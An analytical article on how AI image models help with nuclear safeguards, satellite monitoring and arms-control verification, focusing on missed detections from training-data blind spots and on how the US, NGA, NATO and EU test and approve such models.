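Inspectors cannot be at a nuclear plant all the time, so the IAEA and Euratom install cameras and review the footage afterwards. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has built an AI tool to help review it, the Next Generation Model Trainer, which Euratom is now introducing across the EU. According to *The JRC explains* (2026), the tool cut the number of events that inspectors had to review in one six-month period from 700 to 11.

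The tool described in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest within the picture. An encoder already trained on other images summarises each frame, and a small classifier learns to sort the summaries into relevant and irrelevant. Active learning picks the frames for inspectors to label, and the tool applies their labels to similar frames.

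Training a model for each camera avoids several of the blind spots found in satellite-image models, because the camera does not move and the viewing angle and background are nearly the same in training and in use. The remaining danger is that the model will miss an unfamiliar event, and somebody diverting nuclear material would have good reason to avoid the usual routine. If every relevant event in the training footage shows a standard cask of spent fuel leaving by the main door, the model might discard footage of a smaller container leaving by another route.

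The Joint Research Centre claims that the tool still spots "everything that matters", but its announcement gives no figure for relevant events the tool wrongly discarded. The 98% cut in events to review does not show how many were missed, since a tool that discarded everything would achieve a 100% cut. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues ran a validation campaign at the inspectorates, and such a campaign is the right place to measure misses.

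The miss rate is hard to measure for a single camera because relevant events are few. Even if all 11 events were relevant and a full check of the footage found no others, that would only show a miss rate below about 24%, at 95% confidence. At 11 events every six months, it would take more than two and a half years to collect the 59 needed to show a rate below 5%. Pooling results from many cameras would be quicker, but each camera has its own model.

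Inspectors have an advantage over satellite analysts because they have spent years reviewing footage by eye. They can run a new model on old footage and compare its choices with their own. They can also keep sampling the events it discards. Checking one in ten of the 689 discarded events would raise the six-month workload from 11 events to 80, still far below 700. But if the model had wrongly discarded one event, this check would have only a 10% chance of catching it.

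The earlier paper *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* reports that a network located spent-fuel casks in a set of 475 surveillance images with a mean average precision of 92.9%, which is a different measure from the share of casks found.

A newer approach does away with much of the training. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, applied foundation models that handle both pictures and text to the kind of camera images that inspectors review. Such a model turns a picture into one list of numbers and a written phrase into another, and it has learned to give similar lists to pictures and phrases that belong together. A common measure of the match is

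similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where *a* is the list for the picture and *b* is the list for the phrase. The software multiplies the lists together number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists. An inspector can then type "a truck carrying a cask" and look first at the images with the highest scores.

Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried their toolkit during a training exercise. It processed the images overnight, and they presented the results to the participants on the last day. The participants liked being able to search with text, but this doesn't show how many objects the toolkit missed. Text search greatly reduces the need for labelled nuclear images. However, it finds only what someone thinks to search for, so an inspector who hadn't thought of a smaller container would not search for one.

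### A television clip and 320 silos

In 2021 open-source researchers found three fields in northern China with room for 320 new missile silos. Until then, China was thought to have only a couple of hundred nuclear weapons. According to *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026), the search began when Hans Kristensen, Matt Korda's colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, saw a short clip of a military exercise on Chinese state television. He matched features in the clip with commercial satellite images and located a training area of about 1,000 square kilometres where China was building new types of silo.

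Inflatable domes, like those used over tennis courts in winter, covered the silos, keeping out the desert weather and hiding the work from satellites. But hardly anything else in the desert looked like them, so once researchers knew what the domes concealed, they could search for more. The first of the three fields became public on 30 June 2021 and the third on 12 August. The US military command responsible for nuclear weapons soon confirmed the finds.

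Morić and Korda conclude from such cases that large-scale silo construction is now almost impossible to hide. The cases only partly support this, because they show that a determined search can succeed but not how often such searches fail.

A model trained on earlier silos might have flagged the new ones in China, although this is inference rather than a test result. Silo designs are nearly 70 years old and fairly similar across countries, which helped people recognise the Chinese silos. Silos also require a lot of digging. An American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres across, so its builders had to remove around 1,100 cubic metres of earth and put it somewhere.

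But the dome covered the hole and the door, the parts that the designs share. A model trained on uncovered silos would have had to rely on roads, fences and heaps of earth, which many ordinary building sites also have. Cutting the image into tiles would have made the task harder, because a tile 310 metres wide might show a single dome, while a person could zoom out and see dozens spread across the desert. A silo detector would therefore probably have given most of the domed silos low scores.

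Change detection would have had a better chance, because new roads and white domes in empty desert are a large change. An analyst would still have had to pick them out from alerts about mines, solar farms and other construction across northern China, and might have dismissed the domes as warehouses or greenhouses. The television clip showed what lay under a dome.

Researchers could settle the question by training a detector only on silos known before the clip and running it on archived images of the three fields. Because the silos in each field look much alike, this would be closer to three independent tests than to 320.

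### How the other layers work

Satellite images are one of several sources of evidence in nuclear verification. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei explain that IAEA safeguards combine what a state reports, what inspectors find and other relevant information. If software misses a building in an image, another source may still reveal it.

Material accounts cover uranium and plutonium that a state has declared. For each period, inspectors can calculate

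material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200, ships 150 and has 548 at the end. Two kilograms are unaccounted for, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement errors could explain the gap. The accounts make it harder to feed a secret plant with declared uranium, but inspectors can't use them to find a plant that runs on uranium the state never declared.

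Inspectors also check that the material is there and rely on cameras and seals between visits. In 2025, according to Xinhua, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. Most of this effort necessarily goes to declared places.

Environmental samples can expose a place that a state has not declared. An inspector wipes a surface or collects soil, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium, which can remain after the equipment has gone. The International Atomic Energy Agency collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025. Man-made uranium particles led it to conclude that Iran had failed to account for activity at three undeclared places, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2025 that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the particles (Global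 Issues, *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use*, 2025). A detector searching current satellite images could not have found them, however good its training data.

States also supply information, sometimes about places that nobody else has found. The IAEA learned of the enrichment plant at Isfahan because Iran declared it. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement, obliges a state to report more and gives inspectors access to more places, including some with no declared nuclear material. States can also be required to hand over the design of a new facility as soon as they decide to build it, whereas the older rule normally let them wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. With early notice, analysts know where to point a satellite and have more reason to suspect an undeclared building site.

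The layers depend on one another, so they protect less well against a missed image than their number suggests. Inspectors cannot take samples across a whole country, and something has to lead them to the right place. Suppose a model would flag 30% of undeclared sites of an unfamiliar type, and that other sources, such as trade records or tips from governments, would independently point to 40%. The chance that at least one of them provides a lead is

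1 − (0.70 × 0.60) = 58%.

If the other sources pointed to only 10% of such sites, the chance would fall to 37%. These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why a blind spot does more damage in a closed country than in an open one. A lead is also not enough by itself, because someone must then be allowed to visit the site.

### When inspectors are shut out

Since June 2025, the IAEA has had to monitor Iran with few of its usual verification methods. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the only plant inspectors could still reach was the Bushehr power station, which they last visited from 12 to 15 September 2026. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections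 resume*, 2026).

Satellites have continued to produce useful information. In March 2026, the IAEA saw in commercial images that the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged and that a heavy-water plant at Khondab was severely damaged. It reported both findings to its governing board in June, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). These were large changes at known sites, and analysts knew to look for them.

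According to the same report, the agency cannot establish from images how much uranium Iran has stockpiled, where it is, or how many centrifuges Iran has. The agency's last estimate, for the day the bombing began, included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, so by mid-November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks. Grossi has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

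Better training data would do little about most of this, because uranium inside a tunnel does not appear in an image. When images do show activity, inspectors often cannot tell what it means. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that Iran was carrying out regular work at the bombed enrichment sites in February 2026 and that inspectors did not know what the work was. They could have checked in person if they had had access to the sites.

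The other checks that might expose a new, undeclared site are even weaker in Iran. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped giving early notice of new facilities. The IAEA has told its board that it can give no credible assurance about undeclared activity there until Iran applies the protocol again. If a model missed a new building in Iran today, inspectors would therefore have fewer other ways to find it than in almost any other country with significant nuclear activity. Governments still have other sources. Iran recently complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

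### Limits on missiles without inspectors

The United States and Russia have also stopped inspecting each other's nuclear forces. New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, and inspectors visited bases to check the numbers. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again.

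Three months before the treaty expired, Morić and Korda proposed an agreement that would keep the limits but replace inspectors with satellites. Each country would declare its forces and then help the other observe them by satellite, a method they call "cooperative technical means". The table lists the main steps.

| What the other side checks | What the inspected country does | Task for AI |
|---|---|---|
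| Missile silos | Opens selected silo doors when a satellite passes | None named |
| Submarines | Opens missile hatches in port | None named |
| Heavy bombers | Paints a code on each aircraft that satellites can read | Finds, classifies and counts aircraft in radar images |
| Mobile launchers | Marks them and brings them into the open | None named |
| Warheads on missiles | Uncovers the front of a selected missile | None named |
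| Warheads in storage | Spreads sand or lays chains across access roads | Raises an alert if radar shows unusual disturbance |

Governments have monitored arms treaties without on-site inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the SALT II treaty until 1986, using satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. In January 2025 the US government stated with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the New START limits, although inspections had stopped years earlier. That judgement covered only large violations, and it probably drew on secret sources as well as satellites.

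Morić and Korda acknowledge that their plan would leave gaps. Satellite images cannot show whether a warhead is real or a decoy. It is unclear whether commercial images are sharp enough to show if an open silo holds a missile, though those from the best American spy satellites may be. A country could also try to load a silo between satellite passes. Loading a large Russian SS-18 missile took about 12 hours by one estimate, so satellites would have to return more often than that. Morić and Korda argue that small deceptions might succeed but that large ones would become steadily harder to keep up.

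### How much the plan depends on AI

Most of the plan does not need AI. If a country opens an agreed silo at an agreed time, a person can check the satellite image. Training-data bias matters mainly in the two tasks that Morić and Korda give to algorithms: counting bombers and watching warhead stores.

Bombers are a favourable case because they are large, come in only a few types, and stand in the open at known bases. Morić and Korda illustrate the idea with radar images of one Russian air base, Dyagilevo, in which an algorithm found and classified aircraft. A demonstration at one base cannot show how the algorithm would perform at others, or in snow. But the plan has a second step, in which optical satellites photograph the aircraft and people read the codes.

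Missed detections would tend to make a country look compliant. Suppose a country declares 20 bombers at a base but keeps 22 there, and the algorithm misses two. The count would match the declaration, so nobody would have a reason to look again. False alarms would cause disputes, but the two sides could resolve them by examining the images.

The inspecting side could use the painted codes to measure the problem. If a country declared 20 coded bombers at a base and people could read all 20 codes in an optical image, the inspecting side would know how many the algorithm should find in a radar image taken at about the same time. Each comparison would be a labelled test case. However, the comparisons would cover only declared aircraft, because a new type of bomber at an undeclared airfield would carry no code.

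Watching warhead stores depends more on the software. Satellites do not watch a site continuously, so they would probably miss most of the trucks, but radar can reveal where the trucks have been, because their wheels disturb the ground. Sand makes the tracks clearer, and a truck that drags a heavy chain out of place leaves a distinctive pattern. The algorithm would have to learn which disturbances are ordinary. If its training examples came from a dry summer, rain or melting snow could set off so many false alarms that operators made it less sensitive. It might then miss a real convoy.

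The harm from a missed detection depends on what the agreement limits. If one side had 700 deployed launchers and the other side missed 5% of them, its count would be 35 too low, which would hardly change the balance between two forces of that size. But a state without nuclear weapons might need only one hidden enrichment plant to build its first bomb. A detection rate good enough for counting launchers could therefore be far too low for finding undeclared nuclear sites.

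Morić and Korda hope China might eventually join. It has shared much less about its forces than the other two countries have, so developers would probably have fewer reliable labels for Chinese launchers. Unequal detection rates, which Al-Sayed studies, could then make one country's forces look smaller than they are. The three governments could reduce this problem by exchanging labelled images of their own launchers before counting began, though each would have to trust that the others had not left out their newest designs.

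## What missed detections could lead to: analyses by security researchers

Nobody has publicly traced a war, a secret bomb or a broken treaty to an image model's missed detection, so researchers who write about such outcomes rely on argument and scenarios. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer call the routes from military AI to nuclear war relatively underexplored and ask for more work on specific crises. SIPRI also held a two-day workshop in Stockholm based on three scenarios, and the participants included experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Such work can show how a missed detection might cause harm and where the chain of events might stop, but not how likely the harm is.

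### Failures that testing does not reveal

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines what happens when military systems receive data unlike the data their developers used. The study concerns autonomous systems, including weapons, but the same problems affect software that screens satellite images. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common problems: incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between the data in development and in use. In a search for launchers, cloud may cover half the image, the pixels may be too coarse, the recorded location may be wrong, or the launcher may have a new design. Only the new design involves training-data bias, so better training images would do little about the other three problems.

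Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because an organisation can be sure that some will occur without knowing what they will be. He told UNIDIR (2021) that autonomous systems are unusual because "their failure modes are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". His example in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* is a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. The soldiers acting on this rating have no sign that it is wrong and may have no time to check it. If testing had revealed the fault, they would have known to look for it.

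Spazian and colleagues explain that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a failure when everyone knew some failure would come but nobody could predict which one. But many blind spots in satellite-image AI are at least partly foreseeable. A developer can check the dates of the training images and see that none were taken in winter, and Wąsala and colleagues found their methane model's blind spot by sorting images they already had. An organisation that never made such checks could not easily excuse a missed detection as unforeseeable.

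### Late warning of an attack

A government may get days of warning that an opponent is preparing to fire missiles, or minutes of warning once they are in the air. Image models have little to do with the warning that comes after launch. According to *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for SIPRI (2024), missile-warning systems detect launches with sensors in space and on the ground and use rule-based AI, which follows rules written by people instead of learning from examples. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that many nuclear-armed states have explored newer kinds of AI for early warning.

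Satellite images matter more in the days before an attack. Suppose an opponent moves launchers of a new design out of their garages. The model gives the launchers low scores, so the analyst's queue looks normal, and no other source reveals the movement. The government keeps its own forces at their usual readiness, and by the time it learns of the danger, it has hours instead of days to decide how to respond.

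The least plausible part of this scenario is that no other source would provide a warning. Moving a force of launchers takes orders, fuel and crews, all of which other intelligence may pick up. If the opponent did fire, the United States, for example, would get its warning from multiple independent sensors, as Su and colleagues note.

Neighbouring states have less time to react when a warning comes late. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani airbase in May 2025, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody can review a satellite image in that time, so satellite images are useful only if they provide earlier warning.

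A miss could also lead to escalation that neither side intended. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment and command systems. Russia's Iskander system, for example, can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If a model missed nuclear launchers at a base, an attacker might bomb the base as a conventional target, and the other side might think an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. But much of this danger would remain however well developers trained the model, because even a perfect detector would show only the launcher and not the warhead.

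### When a miss makes war less likely

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. SIPRI's 2025 paper warns that AI could make these forces easier to find. That might tempt one side to strike first, or frighten the other into launching before it lost its weapons. A model that misses mobile launchers reduces this danger, provided the potential attacker knows that it misses them.

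Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker believes its model detects each of them 95% of the time. The attacker would expect to miss one and, if the errors are independent, would have a 36% chance of finding them all. If four of the launchers have an unfamiliar design that the model detects only 30% of the time, the model would miss 3.6 launchers on average, and the chance of finding all 20 would be under 0.4%. An attacker unaware of this might expect to destroy almost all the launchers and start a nuclear war that it would otherwise have good reason to avoid.

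Chernavskikh and Palayer expect key second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term, because an attacker would have to destroy submarines, fields of silos and many airbases. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may be more vulnerable. Even against a small arsenal, the attacker's leaders would have to trust their model enough to risk retaliation against their own cities.

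### A weapons programme that gains time

A secret enrichment plant can produce material for a bomb while inspectors know nothing about it and other governments have no reason to apply pressure. How much time this gives the state depends on whether the model's misses are random or repeated. Suppose a model examines a new image of the plant every month and detects such plants 30% of the time. If each month's result were independent, the chance of a whole year without a flag would be 1.4% (0.70¹²). If the model always misses the same 70% of plants because of their design or surroundings, the chance is 70%. A blind spot tends to produce repeated misses, so buying images more often may not help much.

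Finding the plant earlier would not necessarily lead to earlier action. Inspectors would still need permission to enter, and governments may not disclose what they find. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson showing that states hesitate to reveal violations when this would expose their intelligence capabilities.

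### False assurance about a treaty

Under an arms control treaty, each side limits its forces because it expects to detect a violation in time to respond. If a model misses new launchers, the inspecting side keeps limiting its own forces while its rival gains an advantage. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* also explains that states can do without intrusive inspections if their own satellites reveal enough. Governments that overestimated their models' detection rates might therefore give up inspections they needed.

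A missed detection is less certain to bring much military advantage, since a few extra launchers would hardly change the balance between two large forces. Suspicion of cheating could do more damage than the cheating itself. The article argues that when concealment becomes easier, states need more access to be confident that a rival is complying, but that access also exposes the rival's military secrets. If neither side trusts satellite models or is willing to admit inspectors, they may not sign any agreement.

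### Uneven scrutiny

Suppose countries A and B each have 20 building projects that inspectors should ask about, and a model detects 90% of those in A but 45% of those in B. Inspectors would ask A about 18 projects and B about 9, so A would look twice as suspicious. Checking the detections would also produce more labelled images from A, and retraining the model on them could widen the gap in detection rates. If A decided that the inspectors were biased, it might cooperate less, and they could lose access that satellite images cannot replace.

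Blanchard and Bruun name three broad sources of bias in military AI: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use. Uneven scrutiny could come from any of them. Governments decide which countries to photograph most, developers decide which images to train on, and analysts may search harder where they expect to find something, so better training data would fix only part of the problem. Governments increasingly express concern about bias in military AI but rarely discuss it in depth, according to SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*.

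A gap in detection rates may not change how a state behaves. A state with something to hide might accuse inspectors of bias anyway, and inspectors have good reason to look harder at a country with a record of violations. Inspectors could answer a sincere complaint by publishing the model's detection rate for each country, but that would show every state where the model is weakest.

### How an accident becomes a strategy

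An accidental blind spot affects only the sites that happen to fall within it, but a state that learns of one can put all its hidden sites there. In the earlier search for ten sites, this would cut the detection rate from 82% to 30%. The inspectors might not notice, because the model would perform as well as before on the sites they already knew.

*An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, a conference poster by Jingjie He (2025), describes four threats to AI that analyses satellite images. An adversary might corrupt the training data, prevent the model from recognising a target, work out what the training data contained, or copy the model. She returned to the subject in *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Copying a model or working out what it was trained on could reveal an existing blind spot without any tampering. A state may not need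 to do either, because it knows which of its own designs it has hidden.

Treaties could make blind spots easier to discover. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argues that a monitored state will want proof that a monitoring tool collects only what the treaty allows, so the other side may have to reveal how the tool works. Those details could help a state that wanted to cheat.

It would still be risky for a state to rely on a blind spot to hide a site. The state normally cannot tell whether a model has flagged the site, and developers may retrain the model at any time. Old images also stay in the archive, where a later model could detect the site.

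He proposes six kinds of defence, including quality control of data and models, better awareness among users, and contingency plans. However, according to SIPRI's 2024 paper, which cites work on cyber defence, making a model harder to manipulate often makes it worse at detecting new threats. A satellite model hardened in this way could miss more unfamiliar designs.

### Would one miss matter?

Defenders of AI screening can argue that people miss things too, and the experiments with analysts support this. But two people tend to miss different things, whereas a model repeats its errors wherever organisations install it. Pierson makes a stronger argument for AI screening, that most images would otherwise go unseen.

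Another reply is that no serious user relies on one source. Chernavskikh and Palayer themselves advise checking information across several sources and systems so that operators can challenge what an AI recommends. Cross-checking is probably the best protection available, but it works only if people know how much weight to give each source.

Suppose a tip leads an inspector to estimate a 50% chance that a site has a secret plant, and a model then finds nothing there. By Bayes' rule, an inspector who believes the model detects 95% of plants would lower the estimate to about 5% and might drop the tip. If the model actually detects only 30% of plants, the chance is still about 41%, and the inspector would have discarded good information. Spazian and colleagues caution that adding redundancy as a safeguard can make a system more complex or weaken human oversight.

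### Misses compared with false alarms

In one of the best-known nuclear near misses, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system wrongly indicated in 1983 that American missiles were on their way. An officer named Stanislav Petrov chose not to report the warning. Su and colleagues attribute the error to a malfunction, so it is not evidence about training data. But it shows that false alarms are a real danger, whereas the ways a missed satellite detection could lead to a nuclear crisis remain hypothetical.

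How readily a system should raise an alarm depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a target is real, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs *pM* on average, and raising the alarm costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Raising the alarm is therefore better when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

Searching for hidden plants and warning of nuclear attack need very different probability thresholds, and using either task's threshold for the other would be dangerous. In the search, a false alarm may take up a minute of an analyst's time. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the analyst should look at anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. If a false warning of nuclear attack is ten times as bad as a missed one, leaders should require a probability above 91% that the attack is real.

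False alarms and missed detections can also lead to each other. SIPRI's 2024 paper warns that operators who rely too much on an AI may escalate without checking, while operators who distrust it may disregard correct intelligence. A long run of false alarms could therefore cause a miss by making operators distrust the AI. Conversely, Su and colleagues suggest that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike may push states to adopt AI more widely and quickly, perhaps before they have tested it enough to prevent false alarms.

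Governments have so far concentrated on keeping people in control. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, found no international framework devoted to AI and nuclear weapons. They report that more than 60 countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, endorsed a non-binding text in 2024 that calls for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Human control is a good safeguard against false alarms, because a person can refuse to act on one, as Petrov did. It protects much less against missed detections, because no one is prompted to make a decision when a model flags nothing. But if governments read "informing" broadly, the commitment could also cover how they check image models before relying on them.

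## How models are tested and approved before use

An average detection rate can hide poor performance in particular conditions, so an organisation that buys a model needs test results for each condition. American military rules require much of the necessary information, but they set no minimum detection rate for any condition. The European and NATO texts are mainly advice and broad principles.

### A test report broken down by condition

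Testers should start by listing the conditions and target types expected in use, such as snow, slanted views and each known design of launcher. They then need test images for every item on the list, including images from countries and of designs that the developer left out of training entirely. To know what the developer left out, they need a record of the place, date, sensor and viewing angle of each training image.

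The table shows an invented report on a launcher detector. Each launcher appears only once, and each belongs to only one row.

| Condition | Launchers in the test | Launchers detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar design and country, bare ground, overhead view | 400 | 384 | 96% |
| Familiar design and country, snow, overhead view | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Familiar design and country, bare ground, slanted view | 8 | 8 | 100% |
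| Country left out of training | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Design left out of training | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| All | 500 | 456 | 91% |

The average is high because 400 of the 500 launchers were easy cases. A unit planning a winter search can use the separate rows to make its own estimate. If the unit expects familiar launchers, with 60% in snow and the rest on bare ground, the model should detect about 77% of them.

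The perfect score for slanted views is weak evidence, because eight detections out of eight are compatible with a miss rate of up to 31%. The result for the new design is also imprecise, but the true detection rate is very unlikely to be above 61%, which is low enough to justify a warning to analysts. The report should also give false alarms for each condition, so that an organisation could lower the threshold for snowy images alone and know how much longer its queue would get.

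A model may also detect launchers in snow and from slanted views but fail when the two occur together. Five regions, four seasons, three viewing angles and six launcher designs make 360 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes at least 59 test cases, so testing every combination to that standard would take more than 21,000. Testers therefore have to choose the combinations that are most likely to occur or in which errors would do the most harm.

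Testers should repeat the tests whenever the developer retrains the model or the organisation starts using a new sensor. Retraining can raise the model's average score while making it worse on some cases, as some of the corrections in *FairRSFM* did.

### The Pentagon's test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding rules for operational testing, which checks whether a system works under realistic conditions. Testers must have access to the training data and must use an independent test set that the developer never sees. This set must include both examples similar to the training data and new examples that differ from it.

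Each test strategy must include a data card and a model card. A data card describes how a dataset was collected and labelled. A model card gives test results under various conditions relevant to the model's use, possibly in a table like the one above.

The manual forbids any "common instance" between the independent test set and the developer's data, but does not explicitly require developers to hold out a whole country or design. A tester could take the rule to exclude only identical images, so the test set might include a different picture of a missile site that also appears in the training data. The manual also leaves each programme to decide what detection rate is good enough and how many cases to test.

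Testers must also evaluate the system's users, including whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Missed detections are hard to test this way because nothing unexpected appears on the screen. Testers would have to include targets they knew the model had missed and see whether analysts found them, much as Sandia's researchers did with the letter T.

After a system enters service, testers must be able to detect data drift, a change over time in the data the system receives. A drift monitor, like other tools that warn of unfamiliar images, would probably detect the first snow of winter but not a new launcher.

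The manual applies mainly to models that learn from labelled examples, so it covers an ordinary launcher detector. It excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it probably does not cover a general-purpose model that answers written questions about satellite images. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) offers guidance on testing during development, including on calibrated trust, where users trust a system only as much as its performance deserves.

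### NGA's accreditation of image models

In September 2024 the NGA launched a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the agency's director, hoped it would lead to common standards across the Defense Department, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*. The pilot was to cover generative AI as well as traditional image models, a wider scope than the test manual's. Whitworth stressed the need for positive identification, since a mistake might force the United States or an alliance to apologise. His concern is mainly about striking the wrong target, and a model could address it by flagging very little.

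According to the NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". This description covers procedures, so assessors do not necessarily measure a model's detection rate themselves.

Approving a developer's procedures has a practical advantage because developers retrain models often. The approval can carry over to the next version, whereas test results apply only to the version tested. But a developer with good procedures can still produce a model with a blind spot. For example, the developer could keep training and test images properly separate but have no images of snow in either set.

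In 2026 the NGA invited companies to take part in an accreditation campaign for image models. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process to "validate algorithms", which suggests that assessors may have tested the models themselves. Accreditation could help companies compete for contracts, because their models would count as vetted for operational use. The campaign was due to run until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). A 90-day period ending then would have begun in late April, so new images taken during it would have shown little snow in the northern hemisphere, and any test on snow would have needed archived images.

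Public accounts give the purpose of accreditation but no criteria, pass marks or results by condition. The NGA describes AGAIM as a standardised framework for reliability, safety and trustworthiness, but does not explain how it measures any of them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an accredited model has to detect launchers in snow, or in a country absent from its training data. The agency has good reason to keep test images and scores secret, but listing the conditions it tests would reveal much less.

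Analysts need more detail than a pass or fail result. In the letter experiment, people who overestimated a poor model's accuracy caught fewer of its errors, and an accreditation label could lead analysts to overestimate a model in the same way. A certificate that listed the conditions in which the model performs worst would help analysts decide which images to search again when the model has left them unmarked.

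### What the January 2026 strategy changed

The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, puts speed first in its AI strategy, a memorandum of 9 January 2026. The memorandum calls for the removal of "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation. The testing requirements themselves seem to be among the targets, since the same sentence mentions "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", although "blockers" could instead mean obstacles that delay testing. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

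The memorandum creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. It does not repeal the test manual, but much of the manual is departmental policy, so the board could probably waive many of its rules for a particular programme. Testing that Congress requires by statute would remain.

The strategy also requires the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This deadline concerns models from commercial AI companies, so it probably does not apply to detectors the NGA has trained on secret images. It matters more for general-purpose models that can interpret images. The test manual does not cover generative AI, and 30 days is too short to collect new images from even two seasons. A test archive prepared in advance would make the deadline much easier to meet.

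The Pentagon will judge its AI projects partly by how quickly it deploys them, how much people use them and how they affect missions. It also wants feedback from users within days. Users can report false alarms but not launchers that nobody noticed, so a model with a serious blind spot could do well on deployment speed, usage and user feedback, though not on mission impact.

The strategy also requires officials who refuse a data request from the department's chief digital and AI office to justify the refusal within seven days. This could improve testing by giving testers faster access to images held by different commands, which would help them fill gaps in their test sets. It might also help with the problem Pierson complains about, that secrecy rules keep useful images apart.

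In section 1533 of the annual defence law signed in December 2025, Congress required a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). The framework is due by June 2027. Until then, the Army, Navy and Air Force each decide what evidence is sufficient, and one service's approval of a model carries no formal weight with the others.

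Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, proposes three levels of testing based on risk. A model that helps with intelligence analysis would need only a 15-day review by one service if another had already certified it. Targeting systems would go through the manual's full process. A satellite-image model can fall into both groups, because the same detector can help an analyst study a base and put a possible target on the Maven screen. The department would have to test such a model for its most dangerous use or prevent people from using it for targeting.

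### European advice and NATO's principles

The European Defence Agency helps EU member states cooperate on military equipment and research. In May 2025, its working group on trustworthy AI published *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, which lists risks and gives advice on reducing each one. The table gives four of the risks that relate directly to blind spots.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Main advice |
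|---|---|---|
| Poorly composed training and test data | The two sets are too alike, so the test score is too high. | Set rules for dividing the data and check for leakage. |
| Data unlike the real world | Climate, daylight, sensor position or resolution differs in use. | Collect varied data, fill gaps with synthetic data and detect unfamiliar inputs. |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Developers have too little data to train or test the model on such cases. | Collect or simulate rare cases, test on them and retrain. |
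| Data drift | The model stops recognising objects as the world changes. | Monitor the model and retrain it. |

The list covers the main causes of blind spots, and much of the experimental evidence supports its advice. But it sets no numerical standards, so a developer could test a model on three simulated launchers in snow and claim to have followed the advice on rare situations. The list also recommends "bias-free testing sets", which nobody can guarantee because testers cannot show that a test set represents sites nobody has found. They can, however, document the gaps they know about.

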